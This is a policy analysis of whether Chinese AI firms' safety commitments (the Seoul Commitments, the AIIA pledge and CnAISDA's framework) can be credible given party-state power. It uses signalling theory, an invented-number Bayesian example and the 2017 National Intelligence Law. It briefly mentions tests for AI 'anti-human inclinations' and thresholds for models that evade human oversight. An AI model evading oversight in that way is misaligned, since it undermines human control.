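# Whether Chinese AI companies' safety commitments are independent of state direction

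## What Chinese AI companies pledged, and which bodies drew the pledges up

Companies in China that build large AI models have been making public safety promises since May 2024, when Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, signed an international pledge at the AI Seoul Summit. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic one. Both pledges are voluntary. Critics say they mean little because the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads (together, the party-state) can overrule any company in the country. In their view, a company's promise adds nothing to Beijing's own intentions. Whether the critics are right depends partly on law, ownership and the companies' conduct, and partly on what the companies promised, to whom, and who wrote the pledges.

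The promises made at Seoul cover only frontier models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, defines these as AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore plausibly argue that its newest model falls outside the promises. That argument was already weak for the strongest Chinese firms when they signed. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2025) judged that these firms were producing models at the frontier, especially models with open weights.

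A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still refuse a user, patch a fault or switch the model off. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published weights for download, which gives up that control because anyone with the hardware can run and alter a copy. An open-weight company's safety promises can therefore constrain a model only until the company releases it.

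A safety framework is a developer's published rules for measuring severe risks and responding when a model reaches set thresholds, such as being able to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models. The frameworks usually cover how the developer will secure the model against theft, what safeguards it will put on deployment, and who inside the company is responsible for the result.

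### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.

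Each signatory promises to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give concrete examples of situations that would cross them. It must describe how it will keep each model below the thresholds, and if no mitigation can do that, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to set this out in a safety framework published before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

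The halt clause is the strongest promise in the document, but each signatory sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. It may also revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

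The Seoul text gives a role to home governments, defined as those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Signatories are to define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments, "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit international agreements that the home government has joined. Signatories should also share information too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, again including home governments. If Zhipu followed the text to the letter, it might well consult Chinese officials about its thresholds and show them information it withholds from the public, and OpenAI would do the same with American officials. No signatory promised at Seoul to act independently of its own government, so critics who fault Zhipu for staying close to Beijing are holding it to a standard that the text does not set for any company.

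Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It makes the GLM family of language models and, by Singer's account, ranked third in market share among Chinese suppliers of such models to businesses. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement to the British release that spoke generally about aligning AI with human values and did not mention thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the government added further organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI, the American start-up Magic, and the chipmaker Nvidia. These additions brought the total to twenty signatories. METR still counted twenty in December 2025, so no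 fourth Chinese company had signed by then.

All three Chinese signatories are start-ups. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul or in the months before Paris, although Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in MiniMax and Zhipu. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit to seek more signatories. He cautions that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest, but he does not offer another explanation.

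### The Chinese text beside the Seoul text

The larger companies instead endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a Chinese document launched by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body. Seventeen firms did so on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains the full text and lists the signatories, with DeepSeek under the literal translation "DeepQuest" and MiniMax under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu.

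Besides those two, the signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Volcano Engine (the cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance), Zhipu, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile, and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned telephone operators, so their commitments can hardly be considered independent of the state. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are on both lists, and the other fourteen companies signed only the Chinese text. Moonshot AI, which had by then released a reasoning model that drew attention abroad, is on neither list.

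The two texts cover much of the same ground, as the table shows.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | AIIA Commitments (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated specialists, before each release or update; priority to reasoning and to uses such as health care, finance and law |
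| Transparency | Report capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses; account in public for how the company keeps the commitments | Report capabilities, fields of use, limits and risks; disclose safety measures |
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Name a responsible leader and set up a specialised team |
| Data security | No separate promise | Encrypt operational data, control access, detect poisoned training data |
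| Infrastructure security | Safeguards against hackers and insiders, to protect unreleased weights | Regular penetration tests and an incident-response plan; no reference to weights |
| Open-source release | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, not further defined |
| Halting | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
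| Published framework | Due before the Paris summit | None |

The Chinese promise on safety teams is more concrete than the Seoul one, since an outsider could at least ask a company who its responsible leader is. The Seoul security commitments were meant to prevent theft of the weights of powerful models, while the Chinese ones protect customers' data, business secrets and the servers a model runs on, which any large software company would want to protect anyway.

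Singer describes the red-teaming promises in both documents as aimed at severe threats. That fits the Seoul text better than the Chinese one. The AIIA signatories promised to test for safety and reliability, above all in a model's general understanding, its reasoning and its performance in particular industries. A company could fulfil that clause without checking whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent. The closest the signatories come to a promise about extreme risks is their last commitment, to research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. That commitment does not cover what a company will do if it finds a danger.

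The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official use of it is broad, so a Chinese company can report a full programme of *anquan* testing that consists mostly of content control. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the AI tests run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which leads the AIIA. The academy's test platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also includes tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which the study interprets as possible signs of concern about AI escaping human control.

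The closest the Chinese text comes to thresholds is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" as part of managing risk, which could be read as thresholds. The signatories did not promise to publish their baselines, connect them with catastrophic harm, or do anything in particular when a model fails to meet one. The text also contains no promise to halt. Concordia AI describes the contrast more mildly, writing that the Seoul text places greater emphasis on critical risk thresholds.

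Singer's explanation is that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic years, and that red lines might have looked like a continuation of that crackdown. Ignorance can't be the reason, because in the British release of May 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had called risk thresholds central to frontier safety and asked for thresholds that work across companies and countries.

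Beijing has no evident reason to stop a company from appointing a safety officer, encrypting its data or testing a model before release, and it wants companies to do several of these things anyway. The promise most likely to set a company against its government is to hold back a powerful model, and only Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have made it. DeepSeek, whose models have worried foreign governments most, has not. This narrows the dispute over credibility considerably, because the question of whether Beijing would let a company keep that promise applies only to the three that made it.

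Singer found similar commitments and "sometimes identical language" in the Seoul and Chinese documents, and concluded that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese one. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and AIIA signatories promise clear information on its capabilities, applicable fields and limitations. Companies also pledge in both documents to help solve the great problems of the world or of society. The likeness probably comes from the drafters rather than from translation, because the English in AGORA's copy is almost word for word the English that CAICT issued in a later edition.

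The Seoul commitments may not have been the only model. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that in March 2024, two months before the summit, CAICT and Concordia AI were already inviting Chinese organisations to submit examples of good practice in model evaluation, red-teaming and security controls. After the signing, CAICT pointed companies to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both the Seoul drafters and the Chinese ones could have drawn on these existing practices and frameworks. Either way, comparing the texts can show that the vocabulary is largely foreign, but not whether a company meant what it signed or whether anyone set up the teams or ran the tests.

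### CAICT, the AIIA and the industry ministry

The AIIA Commitments open with a promise of "industry self-regulation". The body behind them is CAICT, a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's technology and telecommunications companies. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's position and contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018, and companies have a commercial reason to take part because a good score helps sell a product. It also runs the AIIA, which had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. It is unclear how much of the December text the companies wrote.

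CAICT followed the signing up. It asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests, so that it could compile best practices. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, while noting that the commitments have no binding means of enforcement. (The companies' answers are a matter for their record.)

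In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline in AI. Singer traces China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that work. If the pattern holds, a company that signs an AIIA pledge gets an early look at its future legal duties, and has good reason to sign regardless of its views on catastrophic risk. Singer is hopeful because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities, so the ministry's backing gives the promises weight. Critics can cite the same fact, since a company's signature reveals less about the company when the pledge is close to what the ministry wants, even though the company is then more likely to keep it.

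Governments also wrote the Seoul text, so state authorship alone does not set the Chinese document apart. Samsung and Naver, both Korean, signed a document that their own government had sponsored. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, by contrast, made a promise to foreign governments on terms those governments had set. These three Seoul signatures are therefore better evidence of a company's own choice than any of the seventeen on the AIIA list, because an arm of the ministry that regulates the companies on that list invited them to sign.

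### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A second Chinese body entered the picture in February 2025. At a side event of the Paris summit a group of universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

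- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and a second research centre under the same ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development

No commercial AI developer is among them.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, studied the association using dozens of interviews and many Chinese documents. They concluded that its main job was to represent China in international talks on AI. As of June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Unlike the British institute, it did not test models, though some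 of its members, including CAICT, did so as separate organisations.

The association's relationship to the government is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's best-known advocate, wrote that it had been "established with government support". Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not say which ministry had given the support. They suggested the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, as one possibility. Concordia AI noted in early 2025 that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the association, although state media had covered its launch at length. That July, the association hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the speakers included the city's executive vice mayor and the head of a centre under the commission. This lends some weight to the suggestion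 that the commission was involved. The officials' speeches are a sign of approval, but they don't establish who can give the association orders.

At that session, Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president and the AIIA's secretary-general, presented a new edition of the companies' pledge together with representatives of Tsinghua and other institutions. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a repost of CAICT's announcement, contains the Chinese and English texts. The framework adds a seventh commitment to the AIIA document's six, promising international cooperation on safety and help in narrowing the global gap in access to AI. The commitment on frontier research now includes a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, which brings it a little closer to the Seoul commitments. The framework drops the reference to "uncontrollable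 elements" in AI agents and robots. Like the AIIA document, it sets no thresholds and includes no promise to halt.

This edition probably doesn't bind any company. It names the association's members, mostly research bodies, as its authors. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek and other key firms were conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader objected in a comment on the article that there had been no second round to miss, because the document was a plan for follow-up work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. A reader's comment is thin evidence, but the repost has no list of signatories and says only that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had backed away from its earlier promise.

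The English and Chinese texts in the bilingual edition differ in a way that hints at the audience the drafters had in mind. The English describes commitments to self-discipline as a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community", while the Chinese refers to the trust of *society* and doesn't mention other countries. The paper that the association handed out in Paris differs in a similar way. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could be catastrophic, while the Chinese proposes to give early warning of such systems and doesn't mention thresholds, though both versions call for scientific consensus on red lines. Small shifts like these can occur in honest translations, but both move the English closer to what a Western safety researcher would hope to read, so the Chinese text is the better starting point for judging the pledges.

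A commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expects a planned international body, WAIO, to replace the association, in effect, as China's main voice on the subject.

### Beijing and the Seoul ministerial statement

On 22 May 2024, the day after Zhipu signed, ministers at the same summit agreed a separate statement committing their governments to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as a model that helps terrorists make chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories. China is not among them, as the law firm Freshfields noted. China is also not among the ten countries that, with the EU, joined the previous day's leaders' declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul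 Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Chinese officials attended the summit in person, and according to the British government, China took part in the discussions on the second day.

Zhipu, a Chinese company, committed itself to thresholds at a summit where the Chinese government did not. One explanation is that Zhipu acted alone. It accepted terms that foreign governments had written, its own government did not join the parallel statement, and no other Chinese company signed up, even though the organisers had asked others to. If Beijing had wanted a Chinese company to sign for diplomatic effect, Alibaba or Baidu would have been a more obvious choice.

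The alternative explanation is a division of labour, in which a start-up represents China among the companies while the state avoids committing itself. Chinese officials attended the summit, so the government almost certainly knew. Singer also describes a habit of launching a Chinese initiative shortly before joining an international one. In October 2023, for example, Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit. Political conditions had changed by the time MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the Paris summit that month as Xi Jinping's special representative, and China signed the final statement. But the timing has a more ordinary explanation, since the frameworks were due by the summit and Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day.

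A difference between what a company signs and what its government signs is weak evidence of independence by itself. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement while its leading AI companies remained on the Seoul list, but that doesn't mean OpenAI was defying Washington. Officials most likely knew of Zhipu's signature and allowed it without having ordered it. Zhipu does not seem to have been punished, since seven months later it was among the first companies to sign the AIIA text, which the ministry's own academy had organised. A Chinese company could therefore promise foreign governments that it would hold back a dangerous model and still keep its standing at home. The promise had no practical consequence for Beijing in May 2024, because Zhipu had no such model to hold back.

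## What a company's pledge can show when its government can overrule it

Zhipu's promise to hold back a dangerous model would face a real test only if the company had such a model and officials in Beijing wanted it released anyway. This would be a conflict case, in which keeping a safety pledge goes against what the company's own government wants. The critics may well be right about how a conflict case would end in China, but that wouldn't mean that the pledge is worthless in the meantime, or that independence from the state is what would make it worth relying on.

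### Three ways a pledge can be independent

People who call a company's pledge independent can mean that the company wrote it, or at least chose its terms. They can mean that the company's own staff decide day to day which tests to run, where to set a threshold and whether a model has crossed it. Or they can mean that the company would keep the pledge even if the government ordered the company to break it.

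A pledge can be independent in one respect but not in another. The AIIA Commitments show little independence in authorship, since a ministry's academy organised them, but each signatory picks its own safety leader and test questions. No company wrote the Seoul text either, but signatories set their own thresholds. A company could also draft a strict safety framework without any help from officials, apply it honestly for years, and drop it as soon as a ministry asks. Conversely, in a more unusual case, a state-owned company might keep a pledge that one ministry wrote despite another ministry's objections, because the first ministry protects it.

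Holding out against the government is the hardest of the three to observe. State direction, in which a government causes a company to act or not act, can work through informal pressure as well as laws and orders. A company that expects officials to dislike a low threshold can set a high one, so no conflict arises. From outside, its record looks the same as that of a company whose government never cared. A long period without open conflict is therefore poor evidence that a company could withstand one.

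The problem also arises outside China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its AI, cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called trust in the private sector's freedom from government influence "critical" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

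### Why cheap promises reveal little

Theorists of international relations have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a state that wants others to believe its threats or assurances has reason to exaggerate. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the 1950s, the United States had to persuade others that it would go to war for distant interests. Schelling argued that a state can make such a commitment more credible by tying its own hands, for instance by making it impossible to back out.

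*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty he will face only if he fails to follow through, as when he makes a public threat and voters would punish him for abandoning it. He sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he can't recover whatever he does next, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands changes what the leader will want to do later, while a sunk cost, in the pure case, only reveals something about what he wants now. The political scientist Lisa Martin credits Fearon with separating binding oneself from revealing one's intentions, which earlier writers had often confused, and uses the distinction to study international bodies in *International Institutions* (Martin 2010).

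CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in its report *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The report gives a public commitment to test models as an example of tying hands, and a large investment in testing facilities as an example of a sunk cost. It also covers installment costs, which the sender will pay over time whatever happens, and reducible costs, which the sender pays now but can offset later. The specialised safety team that the AIIA signatories promised to set up is closest to an installment cost, since its salaries come due every month.

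A government can make a company's tied-hands promise harder or easier to keep. Suppose a company has pledged to hold back a model. Let R be what it would lose in trust and business by breaking the pledge, and G what it would gain by selling the model. Without government pressure, a company that cares only about money keeps the pledge if R > G. If its government wants the model released and would impose a penalty P for refusing, the company keeps the pledge only if R > G + P. If the government instead wants the model held back and would impose the penalty for releasing it, the company keeps the pledge if R + P > G.

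Outsiders can't observe P, and in China it may be very large. There is also reason to doubt that R is large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and Chinese customers seem no more likely to punish a company for breaking a promise it made at a foreign summit if Beijing ordered it to. Customers and investors abroad might punish the company if they found out. But an order to release a model could be secret, and a company with a plausible technical excuse would then lose little.

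Sunk costs have a different weakness. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that intends to exploit a decisive AI advantage gains even more from calming its rivals than a restrained state does, so it will pay any up-front price that the restrained state would pay, and the payment tells the rivals nothing. A company that wants access to foreign markets has a similar reason to fund a safety laboratory whether or not it would ever hold a model back. (The laboratory might still find a danger, which is worth having regardless of why the company built it.)

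In Fearon's model, leaders who tie their hands or sink costs always follow through when challenged. But he noted that this logic does not seem to operate in every real case, and the size of the cost may be part of the reason. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which 1,707 American adults read about a country threatening war over territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The cost of the signal was set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Tied-hands and sunk-cost signals were no more credible at a cost of 2 than at 0, though they were much more credible at 10. Only reducible costs added credibility at the low level. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, which is very different from a regulator reading a company's safety framework. Still, signing a voluntary pledge without penalties sits near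 the low end of any such scale, and it would be surprising if it moved a sceptic far by itself.

### An example with invented numbers

A pledge that is easy to sign can still provide information, some of it about the government. The example below uses made-up numbers to show how much.

In this example, a company is deciding whether to sign a pledge that sets a limit on dangerous models. Its government backs the limit with probability 0.3, is indifferent with probability 0.5, and opposes it with probability 0.2. The company sincerely wants the limit with probability 0.4, whatever the government's stance. If the government backs the limit, the limit holds because the government enforces it. If the government is indifferent, the limit holds only if the company is sincere. If the government opposes the limit, it fails even when the company is sincere, which is the critics' main premise.

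The company's choice to sign also depends on both its sincerity and the government's position. When the government backs the limit, the company signs with probability 0.9, sincere or not. When the government is indifferent, a sincere company signs with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4, since signing is easy and good for its image. When the government is opposed, any company signs with probability 0.1.

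| Government | Company | Probability beforehand | Chance of signing | Both together | Does the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs | Sincere | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | Yes |
| Backs | Insincere | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | Yes |
| Indifferent | Sincere | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | Yes |
| Indifferent | Insincere | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.120 | No |
| Opposes | Sincere | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | No |
| Opposes | Insincere | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 | No |

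Before anyone signs, the limit has a 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.50 chance of holding. The "both together" column adds up to 0.57, which is the overall chance that the company signs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each row after a signature: divide its entry in that column by 0.57. For sincerity, add the three sincere rows:

(0.108 + 0.160 + 0.008) / 0.57 = 0.276 / 0.57 ≈ 0.48

For the limit, add the three rows in which it holds:

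(0.108 + 0.162 + 0.160) / 0.57 = 0.430 / 0.57 ≈ 0.75

The signature raises an observer's belief that the company is sincere from 0.40 to only 0.48, but it raises the belief that the limit will hold from 0.50 to 0.75. The increases differ because companies sign readily when the government wants them to and hardly ever when it objects, so a signature is stronger evidence about the government's position than about the company's sincerity. After the signature, the probability that the government backs the limit rises from 0.30 to 0.47, and the probability that it opposes the limit falls from 0.20 to under 0.04.

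The critics might still answer that the observer would do better to study the government directly, and they would be partly right. If the observer already knew that the government backed the limit, the signature would add nothing, because the limit would hold anyway. It would also add nothing if the observer knew that the government opposed the limit. But if the observer knew that the government was indifferent, a signature would raise both the chance that the company was sincere and the chance that the limit would hold from 0.40 to 0.57 (0.160 / 0.280). In this example, the critics' claim that a company's promise adds nothing once Beijing's intentions are known is therefore true only when Beijing backs or opposes the limit.

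Who invites the companies to sign also matters. Suppose the government does nothing to encourage signing, so that whether it backs the limit or is indifferent, a sincere company signs with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.4. After a signature, the probability that the company is sincere is then 0.56 rather than 0.48, and the probability that the limit will hold is 0.70 rather than 0.75. So a Chinese company's Seoul signature is better evidence that it is sincere, but its AIIA signature may be slightly better evidence that it will do what it says.

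### When the state changes its mind

Going by these numbers, a company's pledge can be reliable because it is not independent of the state, but it stays reliable only as long as the policy behind it lasts.

If a government that backs the limit at the time of signing later turns against it half the time, half of the 0.27 in the two "backs" rows is lost. The probability that a signed limit will hold then falls to (0.135 + 0.160) / 0.57 ≈ 0.52. Signing still raises the probability, which would be only 0.35 beforehand with such reversals, but most of the reassurance is gone even though the company hasn't changed.

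Standard signalling models assume that the sender's underlying preferences stay fixed, but in practice officials are replaced or change their minds. A signal that would be credible if the sender's preferences were stable can fail when they might change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The credibility of a Chinese company's pledge depends on both the company's preferences and the state's, and the state's matter more.

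In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four eras: light regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a loosening after ChatGPT showed how far Chinese firms had fallen behind, and an unsettled period since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. In their account, the leadership favours growth when it feels technologically weak and control when it feels strong. These swings mostly concerned online content and the power of large companies, so they are only loose evidence about limits on dangerous models. They do suggest that a reversal would be most likely when the government thinks it is losing a technological race, because it then has the strongest motive to want a powerful model released. Both the Seoul signature and the AIIA signing date from the period when China was trying to catch up.

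In the example, a company's ability to defy its government mainly protects the limit against a change of policy, so it adds little assurance for an observer who is confident that policy won't change. If a sincere company always defied a government that opposed the limit, and the government never reversed itself, the observer's confidence that the limit will hold would rise only from 0.75 to 0.77, because companies seldom sign when the government is opposed. If a government that backed the limit later turned against it half the time, the same defiance would raise that confidence from 0.52 to 0.63.

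Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that China watchers are too quick to dismiss the idea that a Chinese company could defy the state. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand customers' loan data to a national credit-scoring scheme. For people who handle compliance at Chinese companies, he writes, pushing back against the government is "just part of the job". The example shows that the state doesn't always get its way when companies resist. It is weaker evidence that companies would keep safety pledges, because Alibaba and Tencent were protecting a valuable asset, while a company that held back a finished model against the government's wishes would be giving up revenue.

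### Companies that influence the state

Chinese companies have some influence over the government's stance, which the example treats as outside their control. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules that would have required developers of generative AI to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, a standard that no developer could meet. Scholars objected in articles and at roundtables, and Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly, according to Singer and Sheehan. The final rules, issued that July, required only that developers take effective measures to improve the data in those respects. Ding found a similar retreat in the technical standard that followed, where later drafts dropped a requirement to keep a blacklist of data sources.

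Ding expected the same to happen to the draft rules on AI companions that the regulator published in December 2025. The final version came out on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, a brief on a trade website, reported that the final rules covered far fewer services than the draft. That would fit Ding's forecast, but it is weak support, and the narrower scope doesn't prove that companies' objections caused the change.

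If companies can influence the state, a sincere company might help create the official backing that later keeps its pledge in force. Sincerity and state support would no longer be independent, and a signature on a state-backed pledge would be better evidence about the company than it is in the example. This could happen through pledges like the AIIA's earlier ones, some of which contributed to binding rules.

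The evidence that Chinese AI companies can persuade Beijing to limit their own most powerful models is weaker than the evidence that they influence policy in general. In the cases Ding, Singer and Sheehan describe, companies pressed for lighter duties. None of the cases shows a company winning such a limit, and companies could as easily use the same lobbying skills to turn the state against one. Companies are also far from the only influence on regulation. An earlier Carnegie Endowment study (2023) traced the content of China's AI regulations to academics, bureaucrats and journalists, and Singer noted that Chinese industry lacks direct authority to shape the rules it works under.

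### Sincerity where the state has no view

The other reply to the critics needs no assumption about influence. In the example, the government is indifferent half the time, and the company then decides whether the limit holds. Real pledges cover many matters too small or technical for a government to have a view on, such as which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how hard its testers try, and what a safety team is allowed to see. A sincere company and an insincere one would handle these matters very differently under the same officials.

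A company's sincerity matters even when its government supports the limit, because official support doesn't guarantee compliance. The example assumed that a supportive government makes even insincere companies respect the limit, but the AIIA Commitments have no binding means of doing so. If official support made insincere companies respect it only half the time, the estimated probability that the limit would hold after a signature would be 0.61 instead of 0.75, entirely because of companies that signed insincerely.

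Chinese companies' freedom to set their own safety policies may be shrinking. The same Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and Sheehan reports that many Chinese AI companies had "relatively wide latitude" to decide their own policies on frontier safety, but that since DeepSeek's breakthrough they may hesitate to depart from norms emerging within the party. In the example, that would make the rows where the government is indifferent less likely, and the other two, where the company's own wishes make no difference, more likely.

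## What China's 2017 National Intelligence Law lets the state demand

Critics who think Beijing can overrule any Chinese company usually point to the National Intelligence Law. The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted it on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. Outsiders can't observe the penalty a company would face for keeping a safety pledge against its government's wishes, and this law is the closest thing to a written statement of it. Most of the argument abroad concerns one sentence in one of the law's 32 articles.

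### What the articles require

Under Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and must keep secret whatever they know of it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". These agencies are the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence.

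Article 10 lets intelligence agencies use whatever methods and channels their work requires, at home and abroad. Under Articles 16 and 17, officers with the right approval and papers may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take files and other items. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment there, but they must return everything afterwards and pay for its use and any damage.

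The law also contains protections. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose business secrets, and Article 25 provides for compensation to anyone who loses property by helping the agencies. Under Article 27 a company may report an agency that breaks the law, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate and reply.

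A company has no clear way to challenge a demand before complying with it. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, noted that the law doesn't explicitly allow anyone to refuse a request or provide a procedure for suspending an improper one. Companies might be able to complain only to the intelligence agencies themselves.

The penalties in Articles 28 and 29 apply to people who obstruct intelligence work or leak its secrets. An intelligence agency can recommend that an employer discipline them, and the police or state security can warn them or detain them for up to fifteen days. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. The law sets no fine for companies, so on paper any penalty for refusing falls on the individual executive or engineer. Tanner notes that the law doesn't define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help.

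### The laws around it

Counter-espionage law comes closer to defining the duty to help. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, under which organisations must truthfully provide information to investigators and "must not refuse". Implementing rules of late 2017 treat refusal by anyone with a legal duty to help as showing an intention to obstruct. These provisions cover counter-espionage rather than intelligence work in general, but state security officers do both, so an officer could choose whichever law suited the request.

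China has widened its secrecy rules since 2017. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, describes the 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law and the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law. The 2023 revision protects documents and data related to national security and interests in the same way as state secrets, without defining those interests. The revisions also introduced "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if leaked.

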